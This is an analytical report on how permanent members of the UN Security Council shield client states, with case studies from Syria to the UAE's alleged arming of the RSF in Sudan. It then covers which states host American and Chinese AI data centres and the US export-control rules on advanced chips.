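In June 2024 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed sources, that British officials had pressed African diplomats not to criticise the UAE over Sudan. The British government denied it. Britain led the Council's work on Sudan, so such pressure would have mattered and might have deterred states from drafting a resolution. But two months earlier the Times had reported that the UAE cancelled meetings with British ministers because Britain had not defended it at the Council. Both reports could be true if Britain lobbied in private but stayed silent in public, or if it began lobbying only after the cancellations.

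Britain had commercial reasons to avoid offending the UAE. According to figures that Farid cited, the value of its licences for exports of military aircraft, drones and related equipment to the UAE rose from £4 million in 2023 to £87 million in 2024. Yet in October 2026 its deputy ambassador, Kate Foster, called in the Council for the panel's delayed report to be published, which a government determined to protect the UAE would probably not have done.

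The American record is also mixed. In June 2023, the US Treasury sanctioned a UAE company that had bought vehicles for the RSF. In January 2025, when the United States determined that the RSF had committed genocide, it sanctioned Hemedti and seven more companies in the UAE, and accused one of the companies of supplying money and military equipment. Neither round included an Emirati official. Newsday (2026) reports that later American sanctions targeted Colombian firms and individuals accused of sending fighters.

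Shortly before the January sanctions, the Biden administration told Congress that the UAE had promised it was not arming the RSF. Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs, who had tried to halt arms sales to the UAE, said after official briefings that the UAE was still sending the RSF weapons. In November 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the RSF's weapons supply had to be cut off, but he did not publicly name the supplier.

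The documents show that the United States punished companies in the UAE but avoided accusing the Emirati government. It is reasonable to infer that it did so to protect a partner, but the documents do not establish this. There is no public evidence that the United States threatened a veto or blocked an Emirati name in the committee.

### Other explanations for the Council's silence

The disputed evidence gave cautious governments a reason to wait, especially after the panel's 2025 report. They had less reason to wait after the 2026 findings, and the Council has named suspects in other conflicts on weaker evidence. The dispute also does not explain why so few members publicly asked the panel to resolve it.

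The UAE's role in diplomacy is a better explanation. It supported the peace talks in Geneva in August 2024, and since 2025 it has worked with Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United States on a truce. A mediator with influence over the RSF is useful, so governments that want its help avoid condemning it. If the UAE does arm the RSF, it gains that influence through the same supplies that break the embargo.

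Russia and China did not test Western protection of the UAE. Either could have drafted a resolution naming the UAE and made the United States or Britain vote against it, as Russia often did over Israel. Both have large commercial interests in the UAE and dislike sanctions. Algeria, which has poor relations with the UAE, sat on the Council in 2024 and 2025 and is not known to have proposed such a resolution either. A state on good terms with all five permanent members may not need a patron, since none of them wants to start a case against it.

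### The AI deals in date order

| Date | Sudan | The United States and the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | US sanctions on a UAE company that supplied the RSF | |
| Oct 2023 | | US licence requirement for advanced AI chips sold to the UAE |
| Jan 2024 | Panel calls the supply allegations credible | |
| Apr 2024 | Sudan asks for a Council meeting on the UAE | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company |
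| Sept 2024 | Council renews the Darfur embargo unchanged | US names the UAE a major defence partner |
| Jan 2025 | US sanctions on seven more UAE companies | |
| Apr–May 2025 | Panel "unable to confirm" transfers; Sudan's court case fails | Presidents of both countries announce an AI campus in Abu Dhabi |
| Nov 2025 | Rubio calls for an end to RSF arms supplies | US approves large chip exports to G42 |
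| Sept–Oct 2026 | US proposes a nationwide embargo, then withdraws it | |

The Council was already avoiding mention of the UAE in January 2024, three months before Microsoft's investment and 16 months before the two governments announced the campus, so AI hosting cannot have started the restraint. Older interests are enough to explain it: American forces use Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi, the UAE buys American weapons, and it established relations with Israel in 2020.

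The AI deals may have reinforced the restraint since then. The United States sanctioned the seven UAE companies before the campus, and the later sanctions that Newsday describes targeted Colombians. The change in targets could also reflect President Trump taking office between the two rounds, or simply whom investigators had identified. The chip approvals of November 2025 came weeks after the RSF's massacres in El Fasher, so the war did not hold up the AI partnership, but the approvals are not evidence that the partnership changed what American diplomats did in the Council.

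## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table counts South Africa and Southern Rhodesia as separate cases, because the Western powers protected them to very different degrees.

| Client | Patron | Patron's stake | What it blocked | Means | What it let through | What ended or weakened protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | Russia, often with China | Arms sales, a naval facility, later its own air war | Sanctions, court referral, attack investigations, aid crossings | 18 vetoed drafts, veto threats | Observers, chemical disarmament, two years of investigation | Assad's fall in 2024 |
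| North Korea | China and Russia | China: a stable border. Russia: munitions since 2023 | Full oil embargo, new sanctions in 2022, panel of experts | Hidden vetoes, two vetoed drafts, lax enforcement | Ten rounds of sanctions | Nuclear tests weakened it until 2017; it then recovered |
| Israel | United States | Alliance, domestic politics | Sanctions, observers, ceasefire demands, many condemnations | 52 vetoes, veto threats | Some condemnations, one ceasefire demand | Brief American policy changes |
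| South Africa | Britain, France and the United States | Trade, investment, Cold War strategy | Economic sanctions | Joint vetoes, weakened drafts | Binding arms embargo | Politics in France and the United States |
| Southern Rhodesia | Britain, sometimes with the United States | Control over the colony's future | Demands on Britain, sanctions on Rhodesia's trading partners | Seven vetoed drafts | Sanctions on almost all trade | Britain itself asked for sanctions |
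| Iran | Russia and China | Arms, nuclear exports, oil | Panel of experts, committee work, Hormuz draft | Committee consensus, two vetoed drafts | Sanctions of 2006–2010, condemnation in 2026 | Snapback in 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Possibly the United States and Britain | Bases, arms sales, investment | No known draft or proposed listing | None visible | Panel reports, renewals of the Darfur embargo | Nothing so far |

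### Sanctions and condemnation

Patrons seem to care more about blocking condemnation than blocking sanctions, judging by vetoed drafts alone. Only two of the 18 drafts that Russia vetoed on Syria dealt mainly with sanctions, and only two of the 51 that the United States vetoed for Israel asked states to take measures against Israel. Among the larger groups of vetoes, only those for South Africa mostly blocked binding sanctions. But sponsors decide which drafts come to a vote, so these counts partly reflect the sponsors' tactics.

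The measures that patrons allow to pass are better evidence. In 1981 the United States voted to condemn the Osirak raid and to declare Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights void. Russia and China allowed the Council to condemn Iran's attacks on its neighbours in March 2026. None of these measures imposed a penalty. When other members later proposed penalties over the Golan Heights, the United States vetoed them, and Russia vetoed penalties over Syria's chemical attacks.

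Two groups of votes do not fit the pattern of permanent members allowing condemnation of their clients but blocking enforcement. In October 2011 and February 2012, Russia and China vetoed texts that did little more than condemn Syria and back a peace plan. After the intervention in Libya, Russia had reason to fear that condemnation would lead to force. Russia and China also voted for sanctions on North Korea and Iran, and those sanctions did real damage.

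What the patron stood to lose explains these votes better than whether a resolution only condemned the client or also imposed sanctions. As recognised nuclear powers, Russia and China had something to gain from sanctions on North Korea and Iran, but they shielded some of their own business from those sanctions, such as Russia's coal port at Rajin and China's purchases of Iranian oil. The Western powers likewise accepted an arms embargo on South Africa but refused a ban on investment.

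### When investigators reach the patron

Since 2017 Russia has used its veto to end four investigative mandates, on Syria's chemical weapons, Mali, North Korea and Iran. China joined the veto on Iran and abstained on the other three. In the Syria, Mali and North Korea cases, the investigators had reported on Russian conduct or were about to judge a Russian account of events. The United States says the Iran investigators would have done so too.

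Russia's aim is clearest in the case of Mali. The Council had sanctioned people in Mali since 2017 for obstructing a peace agreement, at the request of the government at the time. Military officers later seized power and brought in Russian mercenaries from Wagner. In August 2023 the panel of experts reported that Malian forces and their foreign partners were using violence against women to spread terror. Later that month France and the United Arab Emirates proposed renewing both the sanctions and the panel for a year. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the proposal.

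Russia had offered to keep the sanctions on Mali for one last year if the panel closed at once, but no other member voted for this, and both the sanctions and the panel lapsed. Russia was therefore willing to accept the sanctions, at least for a time, but not the investigators. Russia could also argue that Mali's new rulers had asked the Council to end the sanctions, but that request does not explain why Russia would have closed the panel first.

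Two votes on Yemen in February 2018 support the same reading. A panel had found that Iran failed to stop missiles from reaching the Houthi movement, in breach of an arms embargo. Russia vetoed a British draft that expressed concern about this finding, then proposed its own draft renewing the panel, which the Council adopted unanimously. Russia thus let the panel continue after it had embarrassed Russia's partner but not Russia itself.

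China behaved differently when the North Korea panel named Chinese companies for years. It disputed evidence and tried to bring the reports under the committee's control, but it never vetoed the panel's renewal. In October 2026 the United States voted to renew the Sudan panel, whose draft report had described weapons flights by aircraft linked to an American contractor. That is only a mild test, because a contractor is not a government. The evidence that exposure leads a patron to close an investigation is therefore strong for Russia but weak for the other four permanent members.

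### How long protection lasts

A patron can begin to shield a client because the patron's own circumstances have changed, even if the client's government has not. Russia and China voted for sanctions on North Korea and Iran and later began to block them, while the same governments ruled both countries. By then Russia and China were on worse terms with the United States, and Russia needed North Korean shells. In Syria, by contrast, Russia protected Assad until the day he fled.

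The patron's politics and wars are a better guide to how long protection will last than the client's. South Africa's white minority government stayed in power while its protection weakened. France stopped vetoing after its voters elected a Socialist president, and the US Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's objections. American protection of Israel has outlasted many governments in both countries. Its best-known interruption, the US abstention on settlements in December 2016, came when President Obama had less than a month left in office.

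The threat of force from outside can also lead a patron to accept measures against its client. The United States was threatening force when Russia agreed to disarm Syria of chemical weapons in 2013, and again when China and Russia accepted heavy sanctions on North Korea in 2017. But China and Russia vetoed the Hormuz draft in April 2026, hours before President Trump's deadline for Iran expired. The earlier resolutions could take the place of an attack, whereas in 2026 the two patrons probably feared that a resolution would help justify one.

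Snapback removed Iran's protection against sanctions even though its patrons, Russia and China, still objected. It worked because both had agreed to the rule ten years earlier, when they wanted a deal.

Protection may have become easier to obtain. Security Council Report counts 47 vetoes on 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, against 36 vetoes on 30 drafts in the previous 25 years. International Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* reports that the Council created eleven new sanctions regimes in the 1990s but only four in the most recent decade the paper covers, and attributes the decline to growing rivalry among the permanent members. Some of the extra vetoes came about because sponsors forced votes they expected to lose, but the fall in new sanctions regimes is harder to explain that way.

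### Do ties to a permanent member predict inaction?

The seven cases cannot show how often a patron makes a difference, because they include no state that misbehaved without one. Political scientists have tried to answer this question with data on hundreds of conflicts, but most have studied whether the Council discusses a conflict, which no member can veto.

Binder and Golub (2020), in *Civil conflict and agenda-setting speed in the United Nations Security Council*, followed 276 episodes of civil conflict from 1990 to the start of 2017 and measured how long each took to reach a formal Council meeting. Fewer than 30 per cent did. Binder and Golub used survival analysis to estimate the hazard rate, which here means the chance that a conflict not yet on the agenda will reach it at a given moment.

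| Factor | Estimated change in the hazard rate |
|---|---|
| One permanent member allied with the state in conflict | No clear effect for about six months, then 63% lower |
| Two or more permanent members allied with it | About 70% lower |
| A permanent member borders it | 80% lower |
| Arms supplies from permanent members, one standard deviation higher | 89% lower |
| Trade with permanent members, one standard deviation higher | No effect in the first week, 94% lower after a year |
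| Civilian deaths, one standard deviation (212 deaths) higher | About 67% higher |
| Four or more elected members allied with it | 214% higher |

On these figures, a state's ties to permanent members greatly delay the Council's discussion of its conflict, and this effect is larger than the effect of civilian deaths in speeding discussion up. But when several elected members are allied with the state, the Council takes up the conflict sooner, perhaps because those members want help with it.

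The alliance measure captures a much looser relationship than Russia's with Assad, since in 71 per cent of the observations the state in conflict had an alliance with at least one permanent member. Alliances, arms sales and trade also tend to go together, and Binder and Golub estimated their effects in separate models, so the percentages cannot be added up.

*Selective Attention* (Lundgren and Klamberg 2022) argues that earlier researchers were wrong to treat the five permanent members as a group. It covers 905 country-years of internal armed conflict from 1989 to 2019 and records whether the Council held a formal meeting on the conflict in each. The Council never discussed Sri Lanka's civil war, for example, but took up conflicts in Sudan 244 times.

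Lundgren and Klamberg estimate that a conflict with 25 battle deaths in a year had about a 35 per cent chance of reaching the Council's agenda, and an otherwise identical one with 25,000 had about a 60 per cent chance. Conflicts in countries that traded heavily with the United States were less likely to reach it. Those in countries that traded heavily with China or were politically aligned with Russia were more likely to, while British and French ties made no clear difference. Lundgren and Klamberg suggest that the United States has other places to deal with a crisis, such as NATO, while Russia has fewer. They concede that Russia's rivals may have raised some of the conflicts in Russia-aligned countries to embarrass it. The Chinese trade result was also no longer statistically significant when they changed the method.

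Some researchers find that the severity of a crisis matters more than the permanent members' ties to the states involved. Beardsley and Schmidt (2012), in *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?*, compared the two explanations across more than 270 international crises between 1945 and 2002. They found that severity and the danger of escalation predicted how far the UN became involved significantly better than the permanent members' private interests did. Frederking and Patane, in *Legitimacy and the UN Security Council Agenda*, also found that the most severe conflicts dominated the Council's meetings, and that arms sales and trade made no significant difference.

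The disagreement comes partly from what each team counted. Frederking and Patane left out conflicts that never killed 1,000 people in a year, which removed many of the small wars that a permanent member could most easily keep off the agenda. Beardsley and Schmidt measured UN conflict management in general, a much broader category than enforcement. Lundgren and Klamberg cite Binder and Golub as evidence that the Council responds mainly to severity, but Binder and Golub concluded that members' interests had a much stronger effect.

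All four studies share a more serious limit when applied to shielding. A finding that severe conflicts get more meetings is weak evidence about whether a patron can stop sanctions, because the Council can discuss a state often without sanctioning it. It has held dozens of meetings on Syria and far more on Israel, and has sanctioned neither government.

*The Politics of Peace Enforcement* (Whidden, 2025), a qualitative study, examines when the Council takes coercive measures against mass atrocities, which it has done in only eight situations since 2005. Whidden compares Côte d'Ivoire, Libya and Sudan, where the Council acted, with Syria, Myanmar and Kenya, where it did not. She argues that the Council acts only when more than 1,000 people have died, UN officials have described the violence as atrocity crimes, and a regional organisation has asked for or endorsed intervention. When a state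 is responsible for the violence, it must also have no ally among the permanent members.

Whether a permanent member shields a state then depends largely on whether that state counts as an ally. China was the main buyer of Sudan's oil in 2006, yet it abstained and let the Council authorise peacekeepers for Darfur. Having a patron also did not protect North Korea or Iran from Council sanctions over their nuclear programmes. The spread of nuclear weapons to another state harms a permanent member's own interests in a way that an atrocity in a distant country may not.

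### Drafts that nobody tables

Members seldom put forward a draft that they expect to fail, so the votes are not a fair sample of what members wanted. *Sponsoring Resolutions on Civil Wars in the UN Security Council* (Chiou, Hug and Høyland, 2018) points out that since the Cold War the Council has often approved peacekeeping missions unanimously, because members increasingly sponsor only drafts that are almost certain to pass. Researchers who count votes can therefore learn almost nothing about who had objections.

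Some researchers treat every conflict year without a vote as a hidden rejection. That recovers the missing vetoes but also invents some, because members may have lacked interest rather than feared defeat. Chiou and colleagues instead model the decision to sponsor. Since one sponsor is enough to bring a draft to a debate, each member can hope that another will do the work. In the basic version, a member's gain from sponsoring is

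U × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s₁₄),

where U is the value that the member places on the draft and each s is the probability that one of the other 14 members will sponsor it. If each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that none will is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23 per cent. Sponsoring is then worth only 23 per cent of U, even to a member that wants the draft.

This could help explain why no government is known to have drafted a resolution against the United Arab Emirates. But the basic model assumes that sponsoring a resolution has no drawbacks for the sponsor, and in the Emirates' case the drawbacks of offending a rich mediator probably mattered more than the hope that someone else would act. A later version of the model adds a term that can reflect such drawbacks.

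The selection problem also distorts comparisons between patrons. The United States has 52 recorded vetoes for Israel and none for the Emirates, but this does not show that it would protect Israel more firmly against the same accusation.

Some vetoes do not shield a state from enforcement. In October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that eleven members supported, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The draft backed Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027, but it proposed no sanctions or investigation.

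Russia objected that the text sidelined the Sahrawi people's right to self-determination. The Polisario Front, the movement fighting for independence from Morocco, thanked Russia for the veto, Lederer reported. Russia had helped one side in a territorial dispute, but nobody had proposed to punish that side. Because Russia's own draft also failed, the mission's mandate ended six months earlier than it would have under the vetoed text. A data set that codes every veto as protection of a client would misclassify this one.

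### Discipline in private

A patron may also make its client stop a breach before anyone takes the matter to the Council. The United States did this with two Asian allies that were working towards nuclear weapons.

In the early 1970s the United States withdrew a division of troops from South Korea, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme. His government arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials warned South Korea that the purchase would endanger the wider security relationship and loans for a nuclear power station. They also pressed France and Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that April and gave up the French plant early the next year.

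Taiwan had a research reactor from Canada that was well suited to making plutonium. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 not to separate any plutonium, but its weapons work continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States with evidence. American officials then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

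The Council took no action in either case, so its records look just as they would if the United States had shielded both clients. Historians know that it disciplined them privately because archives have opened and a defector has told his story. It would be just as hard to tell whether a patron is privately disciplining a client now. If a client has a clean record in the Council, its patron may have restrained it, protected it, or never had to do either.

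The South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programmes threatened the United States as well as the clients' neighbours, because a bomb could have drawn American forces into a war with North Korea or China. Both clients also depended on American protection and nuclear fuel that they could not easily replace, and the United States was willing to threaten to withdraw them.

Patrons were more likely to shield a client when they lacked leverage over it or the will to use that leverage. Israel built its reactor at Dimona with French help, before it relied heavily on American weapons. President Kennedy pressed for inspections in 1963, and American scientists visited the site several times, but in 1969 President Nixon dropped the demand and accepted an arsenal that Israel would not declare. China has more leverage over North Korea than the United States had over South Korea, because it could cut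 off most of North Korea's oil. But China fears the collapse of the North Korean government, which a cutoff might cause, more than it fears the country's nuclear weapons.

The United States tried to discipline the Emirates mildly by getting them to promise not to arm the Rapid Support Forces. Its control over chip exports gave it leverage, but there is no public sign that it made the exports conditional on that promise. Cargo flights through Chad are also harder to check than a reactor that inspectors visit.

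Even the successes were incomplete. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000. The agency's board recorded serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. The quantities were tiny and the work had stopped. South Korea had also disclosed the work and cooperated with inspectors, which Syria, North Korea and Iran had not done before their referrals.

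## Which states host American and Chinese AI, and on what terms

An AI-hosting state is one where another country's companies run, supply or are the main users of large AI data centres. The largest site that American companies plan abroad is in Abu Dhabi, and most of it has not been built yet. Chinese companies rent computing power mainly in Southeast Asia, where it runs largely on American chips. The United States could stop the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programmes in private because both allies needed its protection and nuclear fuel. Its influence over an AI-hosting state would likewise depend on what the host could not replace, and also on what American companies stood to lose in a dispute.

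### Where the chips are and who owns them

Governments do not publish inventories of AI chips, so researchers have to estimate where compute is. The research group Epoch AI used customs records, which work well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. As of October 2026, its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together received less than a fifth. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

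The Chinese figure is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated Epoch's data on Chinese AI computing as a lower bound because they covered only verified systems.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch converts chips into Nvidia H100 equivalents using their maximum rated speed, which is only a rough guide to real performance, and its count does not include every owner.

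Neither figure shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many of these machines through cloud services. A Malaysian company can own a data centre full of American chips and rent all of it to a firm in Shanghai.

Companies describe their plans in units of electric power. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In one Saudi plan, 84 megawatts corresponds to about 27,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or about 320 per megawatt.

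### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi company in which Microsoft invested in 2024, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42.

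Construction has begun on the first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE. OpenAI said in 2025 that G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. On 26 October 2026, the first 200 megawatts were still expected to start during the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Even if they start on time, only 4 per cent of the planned campus will be running at the end of 2026. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

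American companies also run older sites in the Emirates, including Amazon's cloud data centres. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had already brought in chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to advanced American chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The White House said in 2025 that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and would bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep the technology from reaching others.

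In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It attached strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish their full terms, so outsiders cannot tell which breaches would lead either company to lose its licence. At the Saudi ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts. That is a little over half of the 200 megawatts due at Stargate UAE in 2026, and about a ninth of the whole project. G42 will need many more licences to fill the rest, so the United States can slow the project by not issuing them.

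### What the Iran war did to the Gulf sites

In March 2026 Iran fired on Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's regional cloud services were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and claimed to show its location. The Straits Times reported that the site is actually near Al Dhafra, an air base that American troops use.

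Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising the plan. After the first phase, the officials would probably spread the project across the country instead of building it on a single campus, put some facilities underground or inside mountains, and add interceptors against drones and missiles. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a decision or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

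The attacks probably make the Emirates more dependent on the United States, because a data centre next to an air base needs the same air defences as the base. They may also make investors hesitate. In April, Epoch AI expected that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably not derail the industry's expansion.

### Saudi Arabia

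Saudi Arabia's AI plans are as large as the Emirates' but less advanced. Its main AI company, Humain, was founded in May 2025 and belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The state oil company, Aramco, holds 49 per cent, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The Saudi government controls both the fund and Aramco, so it controls Humain however the shares are divided.

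Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, Amazon, AMD, Cisco, Microsoft and xAI among the partners of Humain, the Saudi AI company, and says that its data centres could reach several gigawatts. The loans it has signed would fund much less. On 8 November 2026 a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million. About $293 million would buy chips for roughly 25 megawatts, while $373 million would pay for substations and power lines that could serve a gigawatt, forty times as much.

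In October Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia. An unnamed American customer is to take 50 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported that installation would begin in the last quarter of 2026 and continue in 2027. The new loan may pay for part of this, so adding the 25 and 84 megawatts could count some capacity twice.

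Whether the larger plans go ahead depends on demand. Humain was seeking billions in outside capital and might struggle to find customers (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). Another Saudi company, DataVolt, is planning a $1 billion data centre at NEOM, a development on the Red Sea, and wants to sell its computing power abroad (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). As of August 2026, Amazon's Saudi cloud project was due to open that year (Combs, 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*).

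| Project | Announced | Building or financed | Running in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | 1 GW under construction | First 200 MW due by the end of the year |
| Humain | Possibly several GW | Chips for about 25 MW, grid connections for 1 GW | No reliable total |
| Humain with Nvidia | Up to 84 MW | Installation due from late 2026 | First chips due by the end of the year |
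| DataVolt at NEOM | $1 billion site | In development | None known |

### Bahrain and India

Bahrain shows how a small host can depend on one company. Amazon has run a group of cloud data centres there since 2019, and the country also hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. Amazon could withdraw its services and the navy could withdraw its ships, and Bahrain would have little to bargain with except its territory.

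India is in a stronger position. In October 2025 Google announced that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI centre at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, with the Indian conglomerate Adani as a partner. The site would start at about a gigawatt. India has no alliance with the United States, buys many of its weapons from Russia, and offers American companies a market of more than a billion people. A state can therefore host American AI without being an American client in other matters.

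### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil

American export controls give Chinese companies a reason to rent computing power abroad. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, and since 2023 it has also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. But Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China.

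Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). American officials are investigating whether it also smuggled chips into China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Indonesia whose customer was a Shanghai AI firm. Both the owner and the operator were Indonesian.

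Malaysia hosts both sides on a larger scale. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have announced investments there, while ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has rented data centres in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. Malaysia is also a smuggling route. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by that much. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, which suggests that American pressure was already affecting Malaysian law.

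There is much less evidence about sites that Chinese companies own abroad. Alibaba runs cloud data centres in Southeast Asia and Dubai and has a joint venture in Saudi Arabia, and Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. The UAE and Saudi Arabia therefore both host Chinese as well as American cloud companies, despite the Emirati promise to cut AI ties with China. But the companies do not publish how many AI chips these sites contain, and much of the equipment may serve ordinary websites and business software. In 2025 TikTok announced a very large data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará, which it did not expect to open before 2027.

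Few of these sites are likely to depend on Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and China needs Huawei's chips at home. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so.

### The American rule of November 2026

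On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, closed off much of Chinese companies' access to rented advanced chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips sent to any data centre in the world that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

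The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the limit by renting out about 760 of them. The Indonesian site with 2,300 newer and faster chips would exceed it several times over. The rule adds connected sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips across them.

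The rule also applies after a sale, so a data centre that bought its chips lawfully needs a licence if it later takes on a large Chinese customer. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they "face future export restrictions".

Exports of all advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system on states that tolerate evasion. Morrison Foerster says the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. Lennart Heim, an expert on AI hardware, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export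 Controls* that those groups have included the Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2023.

The effects came quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites Korean press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. It adds that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips and that banks have reportedly paused loans for such projects. These are early, second-hand reports, and the companies could still win licences. The paper also notes that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States itself and use them from abroad.

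### Who controls each site

| Host | Owner | Operator | Users | What an outside power can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates (Stargate UAE) | A group led by G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI, Emirati agencies and companies, customers abroad | United States: new chips, AI models, cloud services, expert staff |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | Saudi state funds and Aramco | Humain, with American partners | Saudi customers, at least one American company | United States: new chips and software support, with less hold on daily operation |
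| Bahrain | Amazon | Amazon | Cloud customers in the region | United States: almost everything |
| India (Visakhapatnam, planned) | Google and Indian partners | Google | Google and its customers | United States: chips, models, cloud services |
| Malaysia | Local, Singaporean, American and Chinese investors | Data centre and cloud companies | American and Chinese companies | United States: new chips and servers. China: tenants and investment |

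Access to a model or a cloud account is the fastest thing to cut, because a company can end it within hours. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. That September, a week after the United States vetoed the sixth Gaza draft, Microsoft disabled services that an Israeli military intelligence unit had used for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A client can therefore have its patron's full protection in the Council and still lose the services of the patron's companies.

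Chips that a host already has are harder to disable. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its products contain no kill switch. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains that American policymakers are interested in location verification, which would tell regulators where a chip is. This could reveal that someone had moved a chip but would not stop it from working. If the Emirates took over Stargate UAE in a dispute, they would have working hardware but would lose OpenAI's latest models, the engineers who know the system, repairs and future chips.

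The United States usually forbids buyers of its weapons to pass them on without permission, and under the November rule it claims similar control over chips after export. An air force without spare parts loses aircraft within months, whereas a data centre without new chips might run for years but fall behind as rivals install faster ones. Arms buyers also have more alternatives than chip buyers. The Emirates fly French fighters as well as American ones, but no other country can yet match the quantity and quality of AI chips that Nvidia and its American competitors offer.

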